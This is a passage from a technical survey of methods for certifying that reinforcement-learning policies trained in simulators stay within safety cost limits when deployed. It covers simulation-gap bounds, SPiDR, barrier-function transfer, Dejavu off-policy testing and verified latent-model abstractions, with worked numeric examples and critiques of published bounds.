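| On-policy bisimulation distance, exact | 13.9 | 22.9 | Deploy |

All five bounds are valid, so none of them leads the operator to approve a dangerous machine, but three lead the operator to refuse a safe one. Any machine with a failure rate of up to 0.00337 would meet the limit. With the tight lemma, the operator can approve rates only up to 0.00292, and with the classic lemma, only up to 0.00262.

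The bisimulation calculation in the fourth row doesn't need extra measurements. If the engineer knows that the deployed rate is within 0.002 of the tested rate of 0.001, the deployed rate is at most 0.003. The lemma uses only the difference of 0.002, while the bisimulation calculation also uses the tested rate.

When the inputs are known for certain, the operator can compute several bounds and use the smallest. This is riskier with bounds estimated from data. If each of five bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the smallest has up to a 25% chance of being too low. The tested cost usually comes from a finite number of simulator runs, so it also needs an allowance for sampling error.

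The rule can also be applied during training, by subtracting the bound from the limit to get a stricter training limit. For the machine under the tight lemma, that limit is 8.5. A loose bound then leads to a slower or more cautious policy instead of a decision not to deploy. But the same margin applies in every state, even if the simulator is accurate in most of them.

### Adding the gap to the training cost

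*SPiDR* instead puts the margin into the cost of each step. Its starting point is the Wasserstein bound that averages over the states visited in the simulator. That bound is a sum over steps, so the engineer can add each step's share to that step's cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L_C\, W(s,a)$$

Here $W(s,a)$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the real next-state distribution and that of any simulator in a randomised family, and $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost value in deployment. If a policy's average penalised cost in the simulators is within the limit, its real cost is too.

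For the machine with a single simulator, $W$ is 0.002 and $L_C$ is 77.10, so the penalty is 0.153 for each working step. The simulated machine has 90.99 discounted working steps, so the penalty adds 13.89 and brings the total to 22.90, which is the true cost in deployment. The published penalty is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee still holds because a larger penalty is only more cautious, but the machine's penalised cost would be about 1,400.

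A system with choices can do better than the machine, because training can find a policy that avoids the states where the simulator is unreliable. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows $W$ or $L_C$ without data from the real system. *SPiDR* therefore replaces the penalty with a measure of how much the simulators disagree:

1. Draw many simulators with random physical parameters, and run the policy in all of them.
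2. At each step, give the same state and action to $n$ further simulators and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Compute the variance of each coordinate of those predictions, and add the variances up.
4. Multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda$, add it to the step's cost, and train as usual with a limit on the total.

Disagreement between simulators doesn't measure their distance from reality, because it is calculated without using the real machine. If the simulated machines have failure rates between 0.0005 and 0.0015, their disagreement is the same whether the real rate is 0.001, 0.003 or 0.5.

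The link to reality is the assumption that, for every state and action, the KL divergence of the real next-state distribution from the average over the simulators is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Each simulator's next-state distribution must also meet this bound. A finite divergence means the real system never does anything that is impossible in every simulator. The assumption may therefore fail completely if the real motors respond with a delay that no simulator includes.

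Under this assumption, and with a bounded state space and a minimum spread in the predictions, *SPiDR* proves that with high probability

$$W(s,a) \le C_1 \times \text{disagreement} + C_2\,\varepsilon + \text{terms that shrink as } n \text{ grows}.$$

Using more simulators doesn't reduce the $\varepsilon$ term. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover that term, but $\varepsilon$ is unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a usable value for $\lambda$.

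In practice, the researchers first chose the weight $\lambda$ so that the penalty was about as large as the cost. They then ran policies on the real system, starting with the largest weight and lowering it until the measured cost was close to the limit. The first deployment needs no tuning on real data, but its safety depends on a good initial guess. When Tangri and Calliess used the method for comparison, they lowered the weight on one benchmark from an initial 7 to 0.1. They chose 0.1 partly by counting how often each value led to an unsafe policy in production. The safety of the final policy then depends more on those trials than on the theorem.

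The experiments are still encouraging. The researchers trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. On the Go1, a step counted toward the safety limit if any joint moved too close to the end of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real systems, while policies trained with the penalty met it on both. On the car, the policy trained with the penalty also performed the task better, because the other policy tended to overshoot the target.

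The Go1 robot trained with another method, RAMU, followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while the robot trained with the penalty completed all of them. RAMU training used a single simulator without randomization, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

In a simulated version of the car task, the researchers trained on a simple bicycle model and tested on a model with tyre forces and motor dynamics. Only the penalised policy met the limit. Ordinary domain randomization still produced unsafe policies when the researchers widened the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Varying one parameter more widely didn't make up for physics that the training model lacked. In each of six simulated tasks, the total penalty was larger than the measured gap in cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

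If the best action in a given state differs between environments, a single cautious policy for the whole family can't be optimal in all of them. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that if two environments have different better actions, each worth $\delta$ more than the other action in its own environment, a policy that can't tell the environments apart loses at least $\delta/2$ in one of them. Han and Feng propose a policy that estimates which environment it is in and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. To compute an on-policy distance for such a policy, the engineer has to include the policy's current estimate in the state.

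### Designing the controller to withstand the gap

One can also measure the gap directly, at many states, before designing the controller. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. They assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work.

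Let $f_i(x,u)$ be the model's prediction for coordinate $i$ of the next state, given state $x$ and input $u$, and let $\hat f_i(x,u)$ be the simulator's random result. A *simulation-gap function* $g_i$ is an upper limit on the difference between the prediction and the simulator's average:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)\,\big| \le g_i(x,u)$$

Unlike a worst-state distance, it can be small in some states and large in others. The procedure has five steps:

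1. Choose sample states so that every possible state is within a distance $r$ of one of them.
2. For each sample state and each input, run the simulator for one step $N$ times and average the results.
3. Fit a simple function that lies above all the observed gaps, plus an allowance $\delta_1$ for sampling error, and keep its largest value as small as possible.
4. Add $L_i r$ to cover the states between the samples, where $L_i$ is a sum of Lipschitz constants, and a second allowance $\delta_2$ for sampling error.
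5. Design a controller for the model that works even if every next state is off by up to $g_i$ in each coordinate.

The confidence level comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If one simulator step has variance at most $M$, an average over $N$ runs is off by more than $\delta_1$ with probability at most $M/(N\delta_1^2)$.

In the main test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target in the Gazebo simulator without hitting obstacles. A controller from the researchers' earlier method, which ignored noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%, had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position. In a second test, it kept a simulated pendulum's speed, averaged over 1,000 runs, within its limits, with a stated guarantee of 93.8%.

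These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they describe only the simulator's average behaviour. If half of the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average path goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence, since they alone give 95% confidence that the collision probability from that position is below about 0.3%, at least in Gazebo.

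The calculation behind the guarantee also has problems. Chebyshev's inequality covers one state-input pair at a time, but the theorem requires the averages for all sampled pairs to be accurate at once. We saw the same mistake in the sample-size formula for bisimulation distances. Even without this correction, the formula gives a guarantee of about 57% for the TurtleBot, not 95.95%, using the stated variances, allowances and 1,000 runs per pair.

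The gap is also oddly large. The gap function allows a position error of about 0.11 per step, but the robot moves only 0.01 per step at the stated top speed and step length. A controller that had to withstand such an error at every step could not steer around obstacles. Either the published settings contain a mistake or the controller was not subjected to the full gap. A reviewer can catch such problems by comparing the allowed disturbance with the largest correction the controller can make in one step.

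### Shrinking the safe set

The drifting-position example showed that a fixed-width buffer around the unsafe states can be far more effective than a bound on cost. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) make the buffer's width depend on how well the simple model matches the real system at each moment.

They start with a *control barrier function*, a standard safety certificate in control engineering. This is a function $b_1$ of the model's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. It is a valid certificate if, in every state, some input keeps it from falling too fast:

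$$\frac{d b_1}{dt} \ge -c_b\, b_1$$

The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary, so a system that always obeys this condition never leaves the safe set.

To carry the certificate over, the engineer needs a *simulation function* $V$, which measures the mismatch between a model state and a real state. It must limit the difference between the two systems' outputs, such as their positions. It must also shrink at a rate of at least $c_V$ when the model follows the real system through a suitable translation of inputs. For each real state $y$, let $\Pi(y)$ be the model state with the smallest mismatch. The new certificate is

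$$b_2(y) = b_1(\Pi(y)) - \varphi\big(V(\Pi(y), y)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the safety margin. The margin is zero when the states match perfectly, and it grows with the mismatch.

It has to grow fast enough. If $r(v)$ limits the effect of any remaining difference in the dynamics at mismatch $v$, the condition is

$$\varphi'(v)\, c_V v \;\ge\; c_b\, \varphi(v) + r(v).$$

If the margin is $\varphi(v) = kv$ and the remaining difference is at most $\rho v$, the condition becomes $k \ge \rho/(c_V - c_b)$. This requires $c_V > c_b$, meaning that the mismatch must decay faster than the certificate allows the system to approach the boundary. With $c_V = 2$, $c_b = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a value of $k = 0.5$ is enough. If $c_b$ rises to 1.9, $k$ must be at least 5, and the larger margin removes much more of the safe set.

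During operation, a *safety filter* checks each command from the ordinary controller. If a command would violate the condition on $b_2$, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it. The filter works with any ordinary controller, so engineers can change the controller without designing a new certificate.

Bousias and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles. Their simple model was a point that could accelerate in any direction. The planned path went through several obstacles. The filter changed the path only near them, and the quadrotor never touched one.

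However, this test doesn't show whether the margin works. The model's state is a position and a velocity, and the quadrotor's state includes both, so the closest model state always matches exactly. The mismatch is zero throughout the flight, and so is the margin. The transferred certificate is the original one applied to the quadrotor's position and velocity.

The conditions on the mismatch also exclude a common kind of error, because they require the remaining difference $r(v)$ to be zero when the states match. A steady wind that the model leaves out would push the quadrotor off course even if the states matched perfectly at the start, as the constant push did in the drifting-position example. Covering this kind of error would take an additional fixed buffer.

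The proof also has a gap, because it treats every input to the model as safe, while a valid certificate guarantees only that *some* input is safe. The model can accelerate sideways at once, but a quadrotor first has to tilt. If the only safe input is one that the quadrotor can't reproduce in time, the filter has no solution. The method therefore needs a separate check that the filter always has one.

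### Testing the new policy on the old policy's data

Engineers can also decide whether to deploy a policy without measuring a distance. Many systems already run under an older policy known to be safe, and engineers may want to replace it with a candidate trained in a simulator. With Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, they can estimate the candidate's cost from the older policy's records in the real environment before the candidate acts there.

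The estimate relies on *importance weighting*. Suppose that in some state the older policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. A step in that state gets a weight of $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ if the older policy braked and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ if it didn't. Let $w_t$ be the product of these weights up to step $t$. Multiplying each cost $c_t$ by $w_t$ gives, on average, the cost the candidate would have had. The real environment generated every transition in the records, so a bad simulator can't distort the result.

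A long product of weights can become very large, so Tangri and Calliess cap it at $w_{\max}$. For a recorded run of $H$ steps, they compute

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(w_t, w_{\max})\, c_t.$$

They also add the largest discounted cost that could arise after the recording stops at step $H$, which is $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ if each step costs at most 1. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this adds only 0.004.

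The engineer then has to decide whether the average of $X$ is below the limit, and wants to stop collecting data as soon as the answer is clear. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping at the first good result would make a false approval more likely. Dejavu avoids this with a betting game. Scale $X$ to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the limit on the same scale, after subtracting the allowance for later costs. The engineer starts with one unit of imaginary capital and updates it after each run:

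$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

The engineer sets the bet $\lambda_n$ before seeing run $n$. The capital grows when the run's cost is below the limit and shrinks when the cost is above it. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The engineer can therefore check the capital after every batch of data and deploy the candidate once it reaches $1/\alpha$.

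The same idea extends to a series of candidates. If every test had a 2% chance of approving an unsafe policy, an unsafe approval would be likely after enough tests. Tangri and Calliess therefore start with a total budget of risk and release one half of it, then one sixth, then one twelfth, and so on, so that the shares never exceed the total. The next test can use the same data if a candidate fails, and it receives that candidate's share of the risk if the candidate passes. Their theorem shows that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most the total budget plus the probability that the original policy was unsafe.

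In the experiments, the two parts were 7.5% and 2.5%. The first candidate then has a risk of 1.875%, so its capital has to reach about 53.

The amount of data this takes depends mostly on the *slack*, the difference between the limit and the candidate's cost. The machine has no actions, so all its weights are 1 and the test measures its average cost in deployment. With a cost of 22.90, the theory gives a minimum of about 1,200 runs on average if the limit is 25, and about 105 if the limit is 30. An unsafe candidate has negative slack, and more data doesn't help it pass.

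The simulator still affects the slack. A candidate trained in an optimistic simulator will tend to have a higher cost in reality, and its test will take longer or fail. Tangri and Calliess use the visited-states version of the simulation lemma to show that the slack is guaranteed to be positive if the training limit is stricter than the real one by more than the gap. A distance too loose for a safety case can be useful here, because an error wastes data but doesn't endanger anyone.

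### What the test assumes

Dejavu's guarantee requires costs to have a known maximum. The runs must be independent, with the same distribution of starting states and the same dynamics each time, so the guarantee does not cover a machine that wears out or an environment that changes. The engineer must not train or select the candidate using data from the current policy's buffer or the results of its earlier tests.

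The original policy must be safe, either by design or because it passed a similar test on its own data. This rules out the first deployment of an entirely new system, unless someone can supply a simple policy that is safe by design.

The hardest condition to meet is that the product of weights must never exceed $w_{\max}$. This requires the older policy to sometimes take each action that the candidate might take. For example, if the older policy always brakes at a red light, its data provide no evidence about what happens when a vehicle doesn't brake.

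The product drifts over a long run even when the policies are similar. Tangri and Calliess show that for a small KL divergence $D$ between the policies, the logarithm of one step's weight has a variance of about $2D$. If the steps were independent, the logarithm of the product would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000D}$ after 1,000 steps. They set the cap at $e \approx 2.7$. To keep a rise of two standard deviations below the cap, $D$ has to be around 0.0001, which is only about twice a value they elsewhere call far too small for a useful change of policy.

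If a product exceeds the cap, the test underestimates the candidate's cost, so an unsafe candidate can pass. The average capped weight shows how often this happens. It is 1 if the cap never applies, and it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks, so the condition failed on all of them. If those averages had been the same at every step, the cap could have hidden a discounted cost of up to 20 on the first benchmark (where the limit was 5), 8 on the second (limit 8) and 1.3 on the third (limit 1.4). These are worst cases, but they mean that the theorem didn't fully cover the policies in the experiments.

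The measured results were better. In separate evaluation runs, Dejavu stayed within its promised risk on all three benchmarks, over 20 repetitions of each, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The benchmarks were a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards, and a walk across an icy lake. The "real" environments were also simulated, and Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic.

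A similar older test, *high-confidence policy improvement*, was also safe but rarely approved a better policy. A method that trained directly in production earned the most but often deployed unsafe policies. *SPiDR* was safe and earned less than Dejavu, but it used no production steps apart from the trials to choose its weight, while Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million on the running task.

### When a distance is worth measuring

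The procedures differ most in what the engineer has to know beforehand:

| Procedure | What the engineer needs | What it promises if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Margin rule | A valid upper bound on the gap | The deployed cost stays within the limit |
| *SPiDR* | A family of simulators close to reality, and a large enough penalty weight | The deployed cost stays within the limit, with no real data before the first deployment |
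| Sangeerth and colleagues | Samples from the target system across the whole state space, and limits on its variance and slope | The average behaviour meets the specification, with a stated confidence |
| Bousias and colleagues | A certificate for a simple model, and a mismatch that dies out quickly | The system never enters an unsafe state |
| Tangri and Calliess | A safe older policy, its action probabilities and many recorded runs | With high probability, no policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit |

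If a safe policy is already running and the candidate is similar to it, testing the candidate on recorded data is usually better than measuring a distance. The test measures the cost that the guarantee is about, while a distance also counts differences that don't affect that cost. The sample-size calculations for the machine showed that estimating a distance can take hundreds of times more data than estimating the cost.

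A distance is more useful when no such records exist, or when the new policy is so different that the weights become unusable. The distance then has to come from something other than deployment data. A manufacturer might guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.003, or an engineer might know the largest possible tracking error from the design of a motor controller. With the manufacturer's guarantee, the operator can approve the machine at a limit of 25 without running it in deployment, although the decision is only as reliable as that guarantee.

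A distance can also be useful when engineers expect to train many policies in the same simulator. A bound that covers every action applies to all of them, whereas Dejavu has to test each candidate separately. The bound has to be small enough to leave room under the limit, and it rarely is at long horizons. If the bound is too large, engineers can still use the distance to choose a simulator and set a stricter training limit, and use recorded data for the final decision.

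## Learning a small model, verifying it and carrying the result back

A *model checker* is a program that computes the probability that a finite model satisfies a property, such as "the system reaches its goal without failing first". If the environment is finite and known, an engineer can use one directly. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine a trained policy with a known MDP and pass the result to the model checker Storm. But many simulators have continuous states and no written list of probabilities, so a model checker can't be used on them directly.

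An engineer can learn a small finite model of the environment from recorded runs, check the policy on the model, and use a distance between the model and the environment to bound the error in the result. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, classify methods partly by whether they are formal or probabilistic and whether they cover one step or many. The small-model method covers many steps and its check is formal, but the error bound depends on samples.

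### The two losses of a DeepMDP

The bounds come from Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, who studied models of a compressed state. An *encoder* $\phi$ maps each real state $s$ to a *latent state* $\phi(s)$, and the model predicts costs and transitions between latent states. With bars for the model, the reward loss and the transition loss are

$$\ell_R(s,a) = |c(s,a) - \bar c(\phi(s),a)|, \qquad \ell_P(s,a) = W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

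Here $\phi P$ is the distribution of the next latent state if the real environment takes one step and the encoder compresses the outcome. If $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions, then

$$|V(s) - \bar V(\phi(s))| \le \frac{\ell_R + \gamma L_V \ell_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the earlier Wasserstein bound with an encoder added, and $L_V$ now refers to the learned model. The formula for $L_V$ again requires $\gamma K < 1$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's transitions under the policy. Gelada and colleagues call this condition relatively strong but note that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

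Gelada and colleagues also prove that if $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are averages over the states that the policy visits in the long run, the same expression bounds the *average* error in value over those states. Neural networks can minimise such averages. In their experiments, they assumed deterministic transitions, so the Wasserstein distance became the distance between two points, and they used the losses mainly to improve performance.

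### From continuous states to strings of bits

DeepMDP's latent states are continuous, so a model checker still can't enumerate them. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use strings of bits instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning method and record its runs.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state into bits, a model of how the bits change, and a *distilled* policy that chooses actions from the bits alone.
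3. Run the distilled policy in the environment and estimate the two losses.
4. Check the distilled policy on the model and widen the result by the bound.

The models used 9 to 16 bits, which allows 512 to 65,536 states. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe angle" into reserved bits, so it never merges states with different labels. The distance between any two different latent states is set to 1, so the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, $K$ can't exceed 1, and the Lipschitz condition always holds.

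For the second step, they use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded runs. This reduces KL divergence, which only indirectly reduces the transition loss used in the guarantee. The encoder tended to map every state to the same latent state. They prevented this by changing the training penalties gradually and replaying rarely used latent states more often.

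The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, so the engineer has to deploy that policy together with its encoder.

### What the bounds cover

For a distance that compares labels, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi}\; d(s, \phi(s)) \le \frac{\gamma\, \ell_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the long-run share of steps that the distilled policy spends in state $s$. The same expression limits the average error in two kinds of probability. One is *reachability*, the probability of ever entering a labelled set of states. The other is *safety-constrained reachability*, the probability of getting to a goal without entering a failure state first. For discounted reward, the DeepMDP bound applies with average losses.

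Another bound covers the distance between two real states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that share a latent state. It is larger by a factor of $1/\xi(s_1) + 1/\xi(s_2)$. In a continuous environment, a policy usually has no chance of returning to exactly the same state, so the factor is infinite for most pairs.

The two probabilities are discounted, which can be misleading for episodes of fixed length. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 200 has a weight of only 0.13, so a discounted value of 0.03 could mean that almost a quarter of episodes fail.

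### Estimating the losses from runs

Estimating the transition loss directly would take many samples of the next state from each state visited, and a running system supplies only one. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit on it from $T$ recorded steps:

$$\hat\ell_P = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big[1 - \bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t\big)\Big]$$

Each term is the probability that the model gave to outcomes other than the one that occurred. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of steps that keeps the sampling error in both losses below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

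$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With their settings of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the formula gives about 33,400 steps, however many states the environment has. It assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run are not independent. An engineer can avoid this problem by using one randomly chosen step from each of many separate runs, but this requires far more data.

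The bound also multiplies the sampling error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the transition loss becomes an error of 0.99 in a probability, so these settings could certify almost nothing even if the measured loss were zero. Getting the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 215 million independent steps. Measuring the outcomes of whole missions gives the same precision with 1.8 million steps.

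The estimate is also too high when the environment is random. Suppose the model of the tested machine has the right failure rate, 0.001. When the machine keeps working, the model still gives failure a probability of 0.001, and on the rare step when the machine fails, the model gives continued work a probability of 0.999, so the estimate averages about 0.002 per working step. If the machine works on 91% of the sampled steps, the bound is 18 out of 100, although the true error is zero.

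### The Wasserstein version and its measured bounds

In a later method, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, put the losses into the training objective:

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \ell_R + \beta\,\big(\text{steady-state gap} + \ell_P\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the last two terms count. The steady-state gap compares the latent transitions under the original policy in the real environment with those under the distilled policy in the model. Reducing this gap brings the two policies closer together. Two auxiliary networks estimate the Wasserstein distances by approximating the functions with Lipschitz constant 1 that best separate the distributions. Training may not find the best such functions, which would make the estimates too low, so the engineer still needs the separate estimate from recorded runs.

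They also changed how the model predicts bits. Suppose the next state is "goal" half the time and "unsafe" the other half, but never both. A model that predicts each bit independently gives a state that is both a probability of one quarter. The new model predicts each bit given the previous ones, which avoids this error.

Training was up to ten times faster than with the variational method and didn't collapse to one latent state. Delgrange and colleagues then computed the discounted probability of failure in the learned models of five standard control tasks, with $\gamma = 0.99$:

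| Task | Latent states | Upper limit on transition loss | Resulting bound on error in a probability | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

The fourth column is the loss multiplied by 99. Since no probability can be wrong by more than 1, every bound in that column is vacuous. A bound of 0.05 would need a loss of about 0.0005, 1/260 of the lowest loss achieved.

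The variational method had similar losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The 2021 paper presents these values as upper bounds on the expected distance and the difference in value, but it omits the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is greater than 1 for any discount factor $\gamma$ above one half.

Merging states explains why the losses are so high. Suppose a car takes exactly four steps to cross a stretch of road that the encoder treats as one latent state. At best, the model can predict that the car stays with probability 0.75 and leaves with probability 0.25. The loss is then 0.25 on each of the three steps when the car stays and 0.75 on the step when it leaves, which averages 0.375 even though the model has the right average speed. Delgrange and colleagues note that their estimate can exceed the true loss, but the two are equal when the real next state is certain. Most of the five tasks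 have deterministic physics, so their high losses are probably real.

Matching the average transition out of each latent state is therefore not enough. Zhu and colleagues point out that a guarantee also requires a limit that holds uniformly over the states that share a latent state. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) defines *faithful* models, which avoid the problem by keeping the full state, but a finite model of a continuous environment can't do that.

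A model can be good even when its bound is vacuous. In the five tasks, discounted reward in the environment and in the model differed by a measured 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale about 100 wide if the rewards are scaled as the theory requires. This is reasonable evidence that the models predict reward well. The failure probabilities are less certain because they come from the models alone. In Acrobot, "failure" means running out of time. If that happened only at step 500, each failure would count for 0.0066 after discounting, and the reported failure probability of 0.002 would mean that a third of episodes fail.

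### An average over the states visited

The long-run average can hide an error completely. Once the two-state machine fails, it stays failed, so in the long run it spends all its time in a state that the model predicts perfectly. The average transition loss is therefore zero whatever failure rate the model assigns to a working machine. Delgrange and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that it keeps returning to the same states. Training in episodes satisfies this assumption because each episode ends with a reset.

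Even with resets, the bound applies to an average state, while a safety guarantee usually applies to the starting state. If the system returns to its starting state once every 200 steps, the error there could be 200 times the average.

One solution is to use the visited-states version of the simulation lemma. The engineer ends each data-gathering run with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, then starts a new one. The average loss $\ell_P$ then weights states by their discounted visits, and $\gamma\ell_P/(1-\gamma)$ is an upper bound on the error at the starting state itself. If the failure rate is 0.0005 in the learned model and 0.001 in the tested machine, the average loss is $0.91 \times 0.0005$. The bound is then 4.5 out of 100, close to the true gap of 4.3.

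These averages are also taken under a single policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an environment in which the data-gathering policy almost never takes an action $a_2$ that leads to a bad region. Errors in that region barely affect the losses, so the model can assign it a reward of 20 when the true reward is negative. The best policy in the model then always takes $a_2$.

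The encoder can become unsuitable in the same way. In their second example, two states look alike while the policy avoids $a_2$, so the encoder merges them. The system reaches the first state with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the second with probability $\epsilon$. Taking $a_2$ earns 2 in the first state and $-2/\epsilon$ in the second. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, then on average a policy that switches to $a_2$ gains 1.98 from the first state and loses 2 from the second.

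Delgrange and colleagues address this by changing the policy slowly. Each update may multiply an action's probability by a factor between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C = 1.2$, an action that the old policy took once in 1,000 visits to a state can rise to at most 1.2 in 1,000 in one update. They prove that the model stays accurate under such updates if its losses are small. The engineer has to estimate the losses again for each new policy, since a series of small updates can add up to a large change.

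### Composing verified policies

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the method to long tasks by dividing the environment into "rooms". For each exit from a room, they train a policy to reach it safely. They learn the latent model at the same time, without a separate distillation step. A planner then chooses a route by solving a small MDP built from a map of the rooms and the success probabilities in the latent models.

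In a test on a grid with moving obstacles, a standard deep reinforcement learning method couldn't learn to reach the distant target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The composed controller reached it with high probability, and the observed success rates were close to the predicted ones.

Errors accumulate along the route. If each of ten rooms has a predicted success probability of 0.99 with a possible error of 0.01, the prediction for the whole route is 0.90, but the guarantee is 0.82. Success in a room also depends on where the system enters it. Delgrange and colleagues estimate how likely the system is to enter each room at each point under a planner that chooses at random, which lets them reuse the rooms' guarantees for other routes.

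### Adding the shift to deployment

All of these bounds compare the model with the environment that supplied the data. If that was the test environment, they don't cover deployment, and the engineer has to add the distance from the test environment to deployment. The triangle inequality allows this for a fixed policy and matching starting states, as it did for a chain of simulators. For the machine, with the learned failure rate of 0.0005:

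| | Failure rate | Discounted cost | Distance to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.0005 | 4.72 | 4.29 |
| Test environment | 0.001 | 9.01 | 13.89 |
| Deployment environment | 0.003 | 22.90 | |

An engineer who checks the model and adds only the first distance gets 9.01 and approves the machine at a limit of 10. Adding both distances gives the true cost of 22.90. In practice the engineer has bounds instead of exact distances. With 4.5 for the model error and the tight simulation lemma's 16.5 for the shift, the total is 25.7, so the engineer would reject the machine even at a limit of 25. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the total holds with at least 90% confidence.

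Adding average one-step losses instead of these distances isn't safe, because the model's loss is averaged over states visited in testing, and the deployed system may spend more time in states where the model is inaccurate. Both distances also have to apply to the distilled policy with its encoder. If a sensor reads slightly differently in deployment, the encoder may produce different bits and the policy may choose different actions, even if the physics hasn't changed.

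The engineer can avoid the second distance by estimating the model's loss on deployment data. For the machine, the true loss would give a single bound of 19.1 and a total of 23.8. But getting that data requires running the policy in deployment, where the engineer could also measure its failure rate directly.

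## Distances used to train representations

An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called its *code*. A new background behind a robot can disrupt this code in the same way as a changed sensor reading. One remedy is an encoder for which the distance between two codes equals the behavioural distance between their images, as defined by bisimulation. Two images of the same robot in the same position have a behavioural distance of zero, whatever the background, so this encoder must give them the same code, and a policy that acts on codes will behave the same way in both scenes.

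Such an encoder could map every photograph of a working test machine to 0 on a line and every photograph of a failed one to 90.99, the on-policy distance between the two states at $\gamma = 0.99$. The time of day would make no difference. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input has to keep the lighting, because the picture can't be redrawn without it.

In this use, the distance is a training target, and nobody computes it exactly.

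### From a distance to an encoder

The on-policy distance comes from Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Castro wanted to avoid both the maximum over actions and the pessimism that it causes. If the environment and the policy involve no randomness, each state has a single successor and there is no transport problem to solve:

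$$d(s,t) = |r(s) - r(t)| + \gamma\, d(s', t')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $s'$ and $t'$ are the next states. Castro trained a neural network to output the distance between two states. Training moves the output towards the right-hand side of the equation, computed using an older copy of the network.

Castro also gives a sampling method for finite deterministic environments. The method raises its distance estimate whenever a sampled pair of steps implies a larger distance. Like iteration from zero, it approaches the exact distance from below, so if it is stopped early, the estimate may still be too low to use as a safe bound.

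Castro's network produces distances, while a policy needs codes. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained the encoder itself, in a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). For two recorded steps $i$ and $j$, with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

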